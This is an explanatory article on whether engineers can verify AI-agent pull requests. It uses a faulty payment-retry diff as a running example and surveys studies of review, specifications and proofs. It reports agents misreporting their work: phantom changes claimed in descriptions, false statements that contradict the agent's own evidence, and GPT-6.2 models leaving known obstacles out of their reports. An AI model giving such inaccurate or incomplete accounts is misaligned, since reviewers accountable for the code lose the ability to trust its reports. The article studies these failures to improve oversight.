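# Reviewing code written by AI agents: whether engineers can verify that a pull request does what it claims

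## What a pull request claims and what reviewers check

In code review, an engineer who did not write a change examines it before it becomes part of the program. Software teams have done this in some form for about fifty years, and for nearly all of that time people wrote the changes. Now coding agents write some of them too. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little human direction. Its work usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes with a description, which reviewers check before it joins the main codebase. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites a count by the code-hosting company GitHub that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026.

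Engineers are still accountable for the code they accept, even when an agent wrote it. GitHub tells users of its Copilot cloud agent that they are responsible for reviewing and validating its output, and warns that the agent may generate code that appears valid but does not reflect what the developer intended. Whether reviewers can meet that responsibility depends on what they can find out about a change.

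### One change, from request to merge

Suppose an online shop's software has a function that charges customers' cards through an outside payment provider. Sometimes the provider's reply does not arrive in time, and the order stalls. An engineer asks a coding agent to add code that retries timed-out payments up to three times.

The agent works on a branch, a separate copy of the code where edits cannot affect the main version. In GitHub's account of its own agent, Copilot, software combines the engineer's task with relevant context into a prompt, a language model analyses it, and the agent edits the code in a temporary environment where it can also run tests. The agent saves its work as commits, which are snapshots of the changes so far, each with a short message describing them. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, Copilot writes these messages itself, and each commit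 lists the agent as author and the person who started the task as co-author.

Then the agent opens a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a page that gathers the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks, and the diff. For the payment change the agent has written one line of description: "Retry a timed-out payment up to three times; nothing else changes." The diff is the display of lines that the change adds and removes, with a few unchanged lines around them. A minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

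```diff
 def take_payment(order):
-    return client.charge(order.card, order.total)
+    for attempt in range(3):
+        try:
+            return client.charge(order.card, order.total)
+        except PaymentTimeout:
+            continue
+    raise PaymentFailed(order.id)
```

The old function called the payment client once and returned the receipt. The new one makes up to three attempts, trying again after a timeout, and raises an error named `PaymentFailed` if the last attempt times out. Raising an error stops the current function and passes the error to the code that called it. That code can catch only the kinds of error it names, and any others pass through it.

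The agent has also added a test, a small program that runs the code on chosen inputs and checks the result. The test replaces the real payment client with a stand-in that times out twice and then returns a receipt, and it checks that `take_payment` returns that receipt. Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds, tests and scans every proposed change. CI runs the shop's whole test suite, including the new test, and every test passes. A reviewer reads the seven changed lines, finds them tidy, approves the pull request and merges it into the main codebase. The shop's next release charges cards with the new loop.

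### Three faults

The payment change has three things wrong with it. Only one of them is plain from the diff. The other two depend on code in files that the agent left alone:

```python
# payment_client.py (unchanged)
def charge(self, card, amount):
    return self.post(card, amount, request_id=new_id())

# checkout.py (unchanged)
try:
    receipt = take_payment(order)
except PaymentTimeout:
    reconciliation_queue.add(order)
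```

The retry count is off by one. A retry repeats a failed attempt, so three retries require four attempts. `range(3)` allows only three attempts, so the customer gets two retries instead of the three described. This may do little harm in practice, but the description is false, and a reviewer can see that from the pull request alone.

The double charge is more serious. When a request times out, the shop knows only that no reply came in time. The provider may never have received the request, or it may have taken the money and the reply was lost on the way back. Payment providers commonly handle this with a request identifier, called an idempotency key. If two requests carry the same identifier, the provider treats the later one as a repeat and does not charge again. The shop's client makes a new identifier on every call, which was harmless while `take_payment` called the client once per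 order. When the call is inside a loop, the provider treats each attempt as a new purchase, and a customer whose first charge went through just before the timeout pays twice.

The change also stops orders with payment timeouts from reaching the reconciliation queue, a list that staff compare with the provider's records to find out who has paid. Previously, a `PaymentTimeout` error reached the checkout code, which added the order to the queue. Now `take_payment` catches the timeouts itself and raises `PaymentFailed`, a separate kind of error that the checkout code does not catch. Engineers call this a regression, meaning that a change breaks something that worked before. It also makes the double charge harder to notice. If all three attempts take the money and all three replies are lost, the customer has paid three times, and there is no queue entry to prompt staff to check.

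The agent's test still passes because its mock client charges no money and succeeds on the third call. The example doesn't require bad intent or an especially careless author, and a person could easily have written the same seven lines.

### From inspections to pull requests

Engineers looked for faults of this kind by reading long before they had pull requests. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes a formal procedure that Michael Fagan developed at IBM. Fagan had come from hardware. He recalls in *A History of Software Inspections* (2002) that teams of hardware engineers who studied a design after exhaustive testing found many defects that the tests had missed.

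A Fagan inspection needs about four people: a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. Each studies the material alone beforehand. At the meeting, a reader paraphrases it piece by piece while the others look for errors. In a design inspection, the reader is usually the coder. The team records errors but doesn't fix them during the meeting, because Fagan found that a team works best with one objective at a time. Sessions stop after two hours, when the team starts to find fewer errors. For systems code, Fagan gave a pace of about 125 lines an hour for each participant's preparation and about 150 lines an hour for the meeting.

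In one systems project, inspections of design and code found about two thirds of all the errors reported during development, before anyone had run the program. In a smaller application at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 of the 46 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing found the other eight, and six months of use turned up no more. These figures are impressive, but the totals include only errors that somebody eventually found, and Fagan was reporting on his own method. He also warned that the results might not be representative of every situation.

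Fagan's sample list of errors from a code inspection includes a routine "PERFORMED one time too few", which the inspectors graded as major. The retry-count fault in the payment change is almost the same error, and line-by-line reading is good at finding it. Fagan also advised that when code touches several interfaces, it may help to include the programmers of the code on the other side in the inspection. At the shop, those would be the people who know how the payment client makes its identifiers and what the checkout code does with a timeout.

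Inspections never became universal. Fagan blames managers' fear of delay, since inspections take 20 to 30 percent of the effort in the first half of a project. A lighter practice spread instead, which Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), define as informal, tool-based, and regular. At Google, for example, the author uploads a change, reviewers comment on the diff, and the author revises it. They repeat this until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me", which means another engineer vouches that the code "is appropriate and does what the author claims it does". Google also requires approval from an owner of that part of the codebase and from someone trained in the style of the programming language, though one person may fill several of these roles.

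Bacchelli and Bird studied what such reviews achieve by observing and interviewing 17 developers and testers at Microsoft, surveying 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorting 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top motive for 44 percent of the programmers, but only 78 of the comments (14 percent) concerned defects, and 65 of those were about logical slips such as a wrong condition. Suggestions for tidier or more readable code were twice as common as comments about defects. The next largest group was questions and answers about what the change was and why the author had made it. Reviewers said in interviews that their main challenge was understanding the change, and the surveyed programmers said that finding defects requires more understanding than any other goal of review. Bacchelli and Bird think this is why review comments seldom mention deep defects.

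The 14 percent is a share of comments, not a detection rate, because nobody knew how many defects the changes contained. It is consistent with the interviews, in which some reviewers admitted that they look for obvious bugs when the code is unfamiliar. Such a review has a fair chance of catching the retry count, but it would catch the double charge only if the reviewer knew the payment client.

Review also serves purposes beyond finding defects. Google credits it with spreading knowledge, keeping the codebase consistent and recording decisions, and says it benefits more from making sure other engineers can understand a change later than from checking that the change is correct. Treude and Baltes give the pull request five roles: reviewing changes, integrating them, recording the reasons for them, establishing who is accountable for them, and letting outsiders contribute. Houck (2026), in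 *What are code reviews even for?*, points out that fully automating review would start to look inevitable if its only purpose were to find defects.

So far, reviewers seem to raise the same subjects with agents' code as with people's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Haider and Zimmermann of 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent-written pull requests. Besides asking whether the code worked, reviewers often raised documentation, restructuring, style, testing and security. But the evidence reviewers want before approving may be changing. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For AI-written changes, 55.2 percent said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was enough evidence to approve, compared with 28.5 percent for human-written ones. In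 the payment change, the critical case is a timeout after a successful charge. Practitioners also said they relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes. These are self-reports, and practitioners may be less careful when they are busy.

### Four questions inside one claim

A pull request's claim is whatever it says, openly or by implication, about how the program will behave after the merge. "Does it do what it claims?" sounds like one question. It is more useful to treat it as four, because different evidence settles each:

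1. Does the description match the diff?
2. Does the code, when it runs, produce the behaviour described?
3. Does everything else stay the same?
4. Is the behaviour described what people wanted?

The questions on this list fall under an older distinction in software engineering, between verification and validation. Verification is checking a product against its specification, which states the required behaviour so that code can be judged right or wrong. Validation is checking that the product meets the need behind the specification. NASA's *IV&V Overview* gives the usual shorthand, which is "Are we building the product right?" for verification and "Are we building the right product?" for validation. Google's *What to look for in a code review* makes much the same distinction when it tells reviewers to ask whether a change does what the developer intended, and then whether that intention is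 good for the code's users. The first three questions on the list belong to verification and the last to validation.

Comparing the description with the diff reveals a mismatch in the retry count. A careful reader might also notice that the description omits a new outcome, `PaymentFailed`, but can't tell from the diff alone whether that matters. When an agent has written both the code and the description, agreement between them shows only that the agent was consistent, and they can both be wrong if it misunderstood the task.

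To judge whether the code produces the described behaviour, the reviewer has to know what happens when it runs, including inside the functions it calls. "Retry a timed-out payment" implies that the customer pays once. The loop looks like a retry, but because the shop's client doesn't reused its identifiers, it can place several separate charges. The double charge therefore falls under this question.

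"Nothing else changes" is a claim about the entire codebase, so one broken caller is enough to disprove it, as the lost orders do here. Confirming it is much harder, because the reviewer would have to find all the code that relies on `take_payment` and work out what behavior each piece depends on. Most of that specification is unwritten. Probably nobody ever wrote down that timed-out orders must reach the reconciliation queue; the requirement exists only as four lines in the checkout file.

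Reviewers can't tell from the code whether the shop wanted this behaviour. Suppose each attempt takes 30 seconds to time out. Three retries done correctly would keep a customer waiting on the payment page for two minutes, and the shop might prefer to accept the order at once and sort out the payment afterwards. The engineer who wrote "up to three times" might also have meant three attempts in all. In that case the loop is right and the description is wrong, but only the engineer can confirm this.

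*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) lends this division some support. It takes seven needs that earlier researchers drew from 900 review discussions and adds four that agent-written changes make pressing. The eleven include consistency between description and code, evidence of verification, impact on the rest of the system, and whether the change is necessary at all, which correspond fairly closely to the four questions. From the studies they compare, Estes and colleagues judge that five of the eleven have become harder to meet when an agent is the author, including description consistency, verification evidence and necessity. Impact is not among the five, but they note that earlier industrial research had already placed consistency with the rest of the codebase among the hardest things for a reviewer to establish. With a human author, reviewers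 met many of these needs by asking that person.

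## Whether the agent's description matches its changes

A coding agent first explains its work in the pull request description, though an engineer can also ask it questions. The description can mislead a reviewer if it is false, leaves something out, or makes claims without evidence.

The payment description misstates the number of retries and omits the new `PaymentFailed` error. A reviewer can find both problems in the diff, but not every omission. For example, if the agent had tried to run its loop against the provider's test server, failed to connect, and used a stand-in client instead, the reviewer would want to know, but the diff wouldn't show it.

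Suppose the agent had also written "All tests pass" and "I checked every caller of `take_payment`". The reviewer would have only the agent's word for both. CI can check the first claim by running the tests again, but neither CI nor the diff records whether the agent checked the callers before it opened the pull request. The agent gave no grounds for "Nothing else changes" either, so the reviewer has only its word for that too.

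### How often descriptions and diffs disagree

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches between descriptions and code changes in 23,247 pull requests by five agents: GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code (*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*). The pull requests came from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks), and maintainers had already merged or rejected all of them.

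That is too many diffs to read, so they computed a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each pull request:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The file-type signal measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, were changed. Task type measures whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". File types have the most weight because they are the most concrete evidence. If an agent mentions new tests but no test file changed, something is wrong.

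To choose a cut-off, two of the researchers read 600 pull requests and labelled each one aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Their labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.892, where 1 is perfect agreement. A cut-off of 0.61 matched the labels best, so pull requests scoring below it were counted as highly inconsistent. There were 406 of these, or 1.7 percent of those scored. The rate ranged from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for Copilot, and from 1.0 percent for test and documentation changes to 4.0 percent for routine chores.

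The researchers then read another 374 of the flagged pull requests, for a hand-labelled total of 974. Of these, 432 were partially or wholly misaligned, and the researchers sorted them into eight types. The most common, at 45.4 percent, was the "phantom change", where the description claims work that is not in the diff. An example would be the payment description saying "Adds a test for three timeouts in a row" when the agent had added no such test. Descriptions that leave out significant changes made up 22.0 percent; the missing `PaymentFailed` is a small example. Another 18.8 percent were placeholders or boilerplate, such as "I'm starting to work on it". These percentages are shares of the mismatches, most of which the researchers read because the score had flagged them, so they don't show how common each type is among all agents' descriptions.

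The 1.7 percent rate suggests that gross mismatches are rare. Agents seldom described tests in a change that touched no test file, or left boilerplate where a description should be. The rate is much weaker evidence about finer errors, because on the 600 hand-labelled cases the score caught only 55 percent of the pull requests that readers had judged misaligned, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms. The count also treats partially aligned descriptions as aligned. Most importantly, the score does not depend on what the code does. The payment change would probably pass, since it has a short description for a short diff, mentions no missing files, and uses the ordinary language of a fix. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss subtle mismatches and that calibrating the cut-off this way makes the overall rate a weaker estimate.

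Maintainers accepted 28.3 percent of the highly inconsistent pull requests, compared with 80.0 percent of the rest. Those they did merge took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 hours for the rest. Some reviewers probably notice bad descriptions and respond to them, and the association held when Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But the inconsistent group received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the rest. The paper also advises reviewers to check for empty diffs and markers of unfinished work, which suggests that maintainers rejected some of these pull requests because they contained nothing worth merging.

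Copilot also strongly affects the result. It produced 234 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4 percent of those. Without Copilot, the published figures give acceptance rates of about 62 percent for inconsistent pull requests and 82 percent for the others, so the gap remains but is much smaller. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 inconsistent pull requests that maintainers merged. Those 112 took about 34 hours to merge on average, so three very slow merges seem to account for much of the 55.8-hour average.

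### How reliable an agent's answers are

An engineer who doubts a description can ask the agent about it. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) measured how often such answers are right in one project, Extractor, whose full history was available. Extractor is a 21,000-line tool that recovers data formats from compiled Apple software. Anthropic's Claude models wrote all of its code and tests over several weeks, with 678 instructions from a person.

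Leith used a language model to split Claude's 678 replies into statements, keeping only those in closing paragraphs, highlighted takeaways and summary tables, where readers are most likely to look. Two models from competing companies checked about 3,900 of these statements against the code, the project's history and the session transcripts. A human researcher reviewed 400 of the verdicts and agreed with at least 93 percent in every category.

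Claude was most accurate on single facts, such as how many tests had passed, getting 94.3 percent right. It was right 91.1 percent of the time when explaining how existing code worked and 89.3 percent when diagnosing why something had gone wrong. Its proposed fixes scored lowest, at 79.4 percent, but that figure counts every proposal the user turned down as an error. Without those, it rises to 93.4 percent.

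These rates are for single statements, and a reply usually contains several. Between 21 and 23 percent of replies had at least one error, even with proposed fixes left out. The true share may be higher, because the checkers scored only a little over half of the 6,818 statements that Leith had kept.

Some of the errors contradicted evidence that Claude had just produced. It told the user that four functions were "called millions of times", although it had counted the calls 33 seconds earlier and found fewer than 300,000 for each. A reader of the reply would have had no reason to doubt the statement. The claim "all tests pass" states a single fact, the type of claim that Claude most often got right. "Nothing else changes" is closer to an explanation of how the code works and is harder for a reviewer to check.

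This evidence comes from one project, one family of models and an unusual kind of software, and the agents made the statements in conversation, not in pull request descriptions. An agent summarising finished work might be more or less accurate. The evidence is at least recent. By contrast, AIDev, the dataset from which Gong and colleagues drew their pull requests, ends on 1 August 2025, which Leith notes was before a marked improvement in models' coding ability.

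### Obstacles that agents leave out

Checking an agent's statements cannot reveal what the agent left out. Before releasing the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, OpenAI tested whether they would mention obstacles they had met, such as a missing file, when reporting on their work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays a finding from the highlights of the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. Both models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about, though they did about as well as it on most other tests of whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions on a page headed "Blocker Deception". The heading suggests intent, but a reviewer misses the same information if the model only summarized its work badly.

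According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. So the surrounding tool affects how complete a report is, and a team that runs the same model through other software may not get the benefit. The problem also may not go away as models improve, since these models were more capable than their predecessor but reported less fully on what had gone wrong.

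### Evidence from the agent's own record

An obstacle that the agent leaves out of its report may still appear in its trajectory, the record of its reasoning, commands and tool output. If the agent failed to reach the provider's test server, the trajectory contains the command and the error. It also contains mistakes that the agent fixed. In Extractor's transcripts, Leith found that 15 of 105 coding episodes had introduced an error that a test exposed and Claude fixed before committing, so these errors don't appear in the commit history.

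Raw trajectories are often too long to read during a review. Estes and colleagues therefore propose that software extract a short summary from the trajectory and post it on the pull request. They compared the eleven things reviewers need to know with what a trajectory records, and rated how far it could answer each:

| What the reviewer needs | What the trajectory can supply | Does it answer? |
|---|---|---|
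| Provenance: what produced the change | The agent, the model and the task prompt | Directly |
| Evidence of verification | Checks run after the last edit, their results and their authors | Partly |
| Consistency of description and code | The agent's final statements, for comparison with recorded events | Partly |
| Impact and completeness | Whether the agent searched for code that uses what it edited, and opened the results | Partly |
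| Necessity | Whether the agent saw a failure before its first edit | Partly |
| Alternative solutions | Edits that the agent discarded or reversed | Partly |
| Rationale | The agent's stated reasons for the edits it kept | Partly |
| Correct understanding | The same stated reasons | Partly |
| Code context | Files that the agent read but did not change, and search results it never opened | Partly |
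| Whether to split the change | Edits grouped by the smaller goal they served | Partly |
| Specialised expertise | Nothing relevant | Not at all |

"Directly" means that the trajectory contains the information, and "partly" means that it contains signals a reviewer has to interpret, which can be difficult. For example, a test that fails and then passes after the agent edits the code may mean that the agent fixed a bug, but Leith found the same sequence where Claude had deliberately broken the code to see whether a test would fail, and then restored it. Telling the two cases apart required reading the surrounding text as well as the pass and fail results.

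Suppose that, in the payment change, the agent had searched the codebase for `take_payment`, found the call in `checkout.py`, and never opened that file. The summary would list the file as an unopened search result. This would not reveal the lost orders, but the reviewer could see that the agent had no basis for saying "nothing else changes" and would know which file to open.

A summary can also be wrong, so Estes and colleagues want every item in it to cite the steps it came from. A program would check that each cited step exists and contains the quoted text, command or file path, and a reviewer who doubted an item could read the step. The program would not check whether the item follows from the step. For example, an item could cite a real test run that never exercised the changed lines. The simplest extractor would apply fixed rules, which can compare the claim "tests pass" with the recorded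 test runs but can do little with a claim like "the customer pays once". Estes and colleagues suggest that a small language model could pick out such claims for checking against the record, although that would bring back some risk of misreading.

They also want the summary to label the agent's reasoning as its explanation, not as observed fact. The trajectory contains both tool output, which records what happened when a command ran, and the model's reasoning about what happened, which can be mistaken just as a description can. In the Extractor project, the user could not find a file that Claude had mentioned, and Claude explained that the file was in its own sandbox, a working area separate from the user's. Twelve lines later, Claude ran the same command in the sandbox and got the same "file not found" error. The file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had failed. A summary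 that listed Claude's explanation as a finding could have misled the reader even if it cited a real step in the trajectory.

Estes and colleagues cite earlier work in which automated checkers chose better patches when they could read trajectories, but the agent's reasoning can mislead checkers as well as people, and sometimes did. Trajectories can also contain passwords and internal addresses, which someone would have to remove before posting a summary where others can read it.

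Estes and colleagues have not yet tested whether these summaries help human reviewers. They plan a study in which reviewers of real agent-written pull requests would see the diff alone, the raw trajectory or the extracted summary. The researchers would mainly measure how often reviewers approve an incorrect change. They would also check whether reviewers' confidence matched the correctness of their decisions, because a page of citations could make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

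## What reading a diff can and cannot establish

A reviewer who distrusts an agent's description of a pull request can read the diff to see exactly which lines changed. But the description is about what the program will do, and the changed lines are only a small part of the program.

### The claim in exact terms

Call the old program P and the new one P′. Let an input x be everything that can affect a run, including the order, the shop's settings and stored records, and the replies that the payment provider sends or fails to send. Let S be the set of inputs on which the change should alter the program's behaviour. The pull request then claims two things:

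```
for every x in S:        P′(x) satisfies the specification
for every x outside S:   P′(x) = P(x)
```

For the payment change, S contains the payments where the first attempt times out and one of the three retries gets a reply. The specification for these is that the customer gets a receipt and pays once. Payments that get a reply at the first attempt are outside S, as are payments that never get one. The description includes no change for payments that never get a reply, so these should still end up in the reconciliation queue.

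Whether the equals sign holds depends on what counts as behaviour. Here, behaviour means what happens to the order in the shop's own system, where it can get a receipt, end up in the queue, or do neither. Log messages and running time do not count. If running time did count, the claim would be false, because an order that never gets a reply now takes several times as long to fail.

A reviewer can now show each of the three faults by finding one bad input. P′ breaks the specification on S if only a fourth attempt would have succeeded, and also if the first reply is lost after the provider has taken the money. If no attempt gets a reply, P queues the order and P′ does not, so the two programs differ outside S.

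Only the retry count is visible in the pull request itself. From the diff, a reader can also be confident that payments without a timeout work as they did before. The old and new code make the same call to `client.charge` with the same arguments, and when the first call returns a receipt, the new function returns it immediately.

### What the changed lines leave out

Suppose an agent submits the same diff to a second shop with the same `take_payment` function. This shop's payment client derives its identifier from the order number, so the provider recognises a repeated request. Its checkout code catches `PaymentFailed` as well as `PaymentTimeout`. There, the change charges nobody twice and loses no orders. The second shop's reviewer should only ask for a fourth attempt, while the first shop's reviewer should worry about customers' money. Because the diffs are identical, neither reviewer can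 tell from the diff alone which case applies.

Several kinds of fact can make the difference:

| Outside the changed lines | How it bears on the payment change |
|---|---|
| Callers | The checkout code does not catch `PaymentFailed`, so orders disappear |
| Called code | `charge` makes a new identifier each time, so every retry is a new purchase |
| Missing lines | No line keeps the identifier between attempts, and a diff does not mark a line that nobody wrote |
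| Configuration | If the web server abandons a request after 60 seconds and each attempt takes 30, the third attempt may never finish |
| Timing | A slow first request may still be in progress at the provider when the second one arrives |
| Dependencies | If the provider's own library already retries three times, each call makes four attempts, and three calls make twelve |
| Stored data | If a later fix saves an identifier with each order, orders already in the database will not have one |

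The reviewer can open other files but first has to work out which ones matter, and understanding them may take far longer than reading a seven-line diff.

Reviewers sometimes need facts that are not in any file. Zietsman (2026) planted faults in five small functions, each violating only a convention of a particular field, and had Anthropic's Claude review each function five times. One function interpolated linearly between known interest rates, where bond-market convention calls for a logarithmic method. Claude missed this in all five reviews. It raised a concern about the order of the data instead, and declared the calculation correct. The experiment was tiny and its reviewer was a language model, but a person who did not know the convention would have had no more information. Zietsman's first version of the test had accidentally included comments that stated the conventions, which gave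 the reviewer something to compare the code with.

### Why no tool can settle every case

Even if the reviewer has every file and every relevant fact, no tool can always tell whether P and P′ behave alike.

No tool can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose we build P′ from the old payment function P by adding a line at the top that runs an unrelated program Q and discards the result. P′ charges the card just as P did if Q finishes, but never reaches the charge if Q runs forever. P′ therefore behaves like P exactly when Q finishes, so a tool that could compare any two programs could also solve Turing's problem. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

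Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never charges a customer twice" is such a property. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether a function has more than a hundred lines, which a tool can easily determine.

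The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't make software impossible to verify. It still allows for a tool that sometimes returns "don't know", and for a proof about one particular program. For example, it is easy to prove that n + n and 2 × n are equal for every whole number n, even though there are infinitely many.

The payment loop is also a simple case. If we ignore declined cards and other errors, each attempt gets a reply, times out after the provider has taken the money, or times out with no money taken. The loop stops at the first reply or after three attempts, which gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible histories. If every attempt has a new identifier, the customer pays more than once in eight of them. If all the attempts share one identifier and the provider honours it, the customer never pays more than once. A reviewer could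 work this out on paper, but would need to know whether the attempts share an identifier, and that information is in a file that the diff does not include.

Coding agents can now produce proofs of this kind for larger programs. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents search for a faster version of an existing program and a proof that the two are equivalent. They found verified improvements in standalone functions and in applications. In the notation above, S is empty because only speed should change. This makes the task easier in one respect, since the old program can serve as the specification. A change that adds or corrects behaviour needs a specification from another source.

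### What a machine-checked proof covers

A formal specification usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs the code must handle, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true when the code finishes. A machine-checked proof is an argument that the code meets the specification, written in enough detail for a program to check every step. Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, includes such a checker. Unlike tests, which check only some inputs, a proof covers every input the precondition allows.

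One property would rule out the double charge:

```
for every order, and every pattern of lost or late replies:
    number of times the provider takes payment for the order ≤ 1
```

The property counts charges at the provider, whereas the agent's test checked the receipt that came back to the shop. The faulty loop never returns more than one receipt, so it would satisfy a specification about receipts. The property is also weak on its own, because a function that never charged anyone would satisfy it. A second condition could require that the shop issue a receipt only when the provider has taken payment exactly once. Even then, the specification would not cover the reconciliation queue, so the loop could have a valid proof and still lose orders.

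To satisfy the property, the shop could derive the request identifier from the order number and send the same identifier with every attempt. The proof would then assume that the provider recognises repeated identifiers, which the shop cannot prove because the software belongs to the provider. If the provider stops recognising identifiers after a day and somebody retries the payment two days later, that assumption is false even though the proof is still valid.

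*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to real changes. For each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents drawn from bug reports in Python projects, language models wrote a formal specification, a corrected implementation and a proof. Ma and colleagues accepted these only after mechanical checks and after other models had tried to find counterexamples.

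One of the bug reports was about a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the box around the plot to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one. Without the second requirement, an enormous box would satisfy the specification. The corrected code calls an existing function to get the points. Proving that function and everything it calls correct would have been too much work, so Ma and colleagues wrote down what the fix needs from it as an assumption, which they call an axiom.

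They then measured how much specifications help an agent, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Working alone, the model solved 85.0 percent of the tasks, as judged by tests it could not see. With a correct formal specification and a tool for checking proofs, it solved between 94.0 and 96.2 percent, depending on the verification language. Part of the gain came from learning where to make the change, but an agent given only that information solved 88.2 percent. When the model had to write its own specification first, it solved between 83.8 and 85.6 percent, about the same as without one.

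The problems were mostly in the specifications. In a separate test, on average only 56 percent of the specifications the model wrote passed an audit. The most common failure, in 42.5 percent of cases, was a specification that covered only part of the behaviour the bug report required. The at-most-one-charge property would also be incomplete if the shop used it as the whole specification for the payment change.

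A formal specification caught errors that tests missed. Other models searched for inputs on which the unaided agent's patches behaved differently from the human-written fix. This reduced the agent's success rate from 85.0 to 58.2 percent, so nearly a third of the patches that had passed every test failed this check. Such differences may not matter to users, but they show how much behaviour the tests did not check. When the agent had the correct formal specification, requiring a proof lowered its success rate by only 0.9 percentage points on average. Giving it a specification in structured English produced the highest test score, 97.8 percent, but the search for differing inputs reduced that to 80.0 percent.

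Ma and colleagues identify three places where the guarantee depends on something other than proof. Nothing can prove that a specification matches what people wanted. An axiom may describe its function incorrectly. And because the verification languages differ from ordinary Python, the proof is about a translation of the patch, which might not match the original. The researchers tested the axioms by running the real functions on many inputs, and compared the reference implementations with the repository's code on at least 100,000 inputs, but such tests can miss errors.

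In the payment change, the dangerous axiom would be "repeated calls to `charge` for the same order take the money once". Assuming it would let someone prove that the faulty loop never charges twice. Running the real client against a simulated provider would expose the mistake, but only if the simulation counted charges. The axiom depends on the fact about identifiers hidden in an unopened file, but a reviewer can at least question the axiom because it is written down.

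This method also does not suit some changes. When Ma and colleagues tried their pipeline on 266 tasks from a harder collection, 22 failed because the change had no effect that their kind of specification could express. Most of these changes only renamed or moved code, but some altered side effects, which are things a function does besides returning a value. Charging a card is a side effect, so a specification for the payment change would have to explicitly include the provider's record of charges.

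Writing proofs, at least, is becoming easier. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. A compiler translates programs into instructions a machine can run, and a verified one comes with a proof that the translation preserves their behaviour. But a port starts from an existing specification. The shop has no specification for its checkout, and if an agent wrote one, an engineer would have to decide whether it was right.

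### How often readers notice a fault

Specifications are usually shorter than the code they describe, but people misjudge them too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error when a stated condition is false. Each participant saw ten short functions, along with assertions that language models had written about the functions' results. Participants could assume the functions were correct and had to judge whether the assertions were.

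They judged 74 percent of the correct assertions correctly, but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence averaged around 4 out of 5 in both cases. The errors in the assertions can be small. In one example from the paper, an assertion checks a function that looks for two numbers in a list that are close together. The assertion should avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skips every pair of equal values, so it wrongly rejects the correct answer for a list that contains the same number twice.

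Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy overall. Poor explanations lowered the odds of a right answer to 0.58 times the odds with good ones. They also made participants more confident than those who had no explanation (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). An agent that submits a specification with a fluent but inaccurate summary could therefore leave a reviewer worse off.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants each use a coding agent to complete six short Python functions. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a set of automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a fault. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the full requirements, edit the code, run it on inputs of their choice and question the agent.

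They fixed the hidden fault in 28 of the 71 usable cases, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants relied on the automatic checks alone in only six of the 71 cases. In 23, their extra checks were general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether its code was right. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the fault. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the fault in 26. Participants fixed the faults in two other cases by reading and editing the code directly.

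One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this fault, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should have been zero and was not. Participants fixed the fault 75 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the hardest task. The agent's test of the payment loop is as uninformative as the cancelled charge, because it passes whether or not the customer pays twice.

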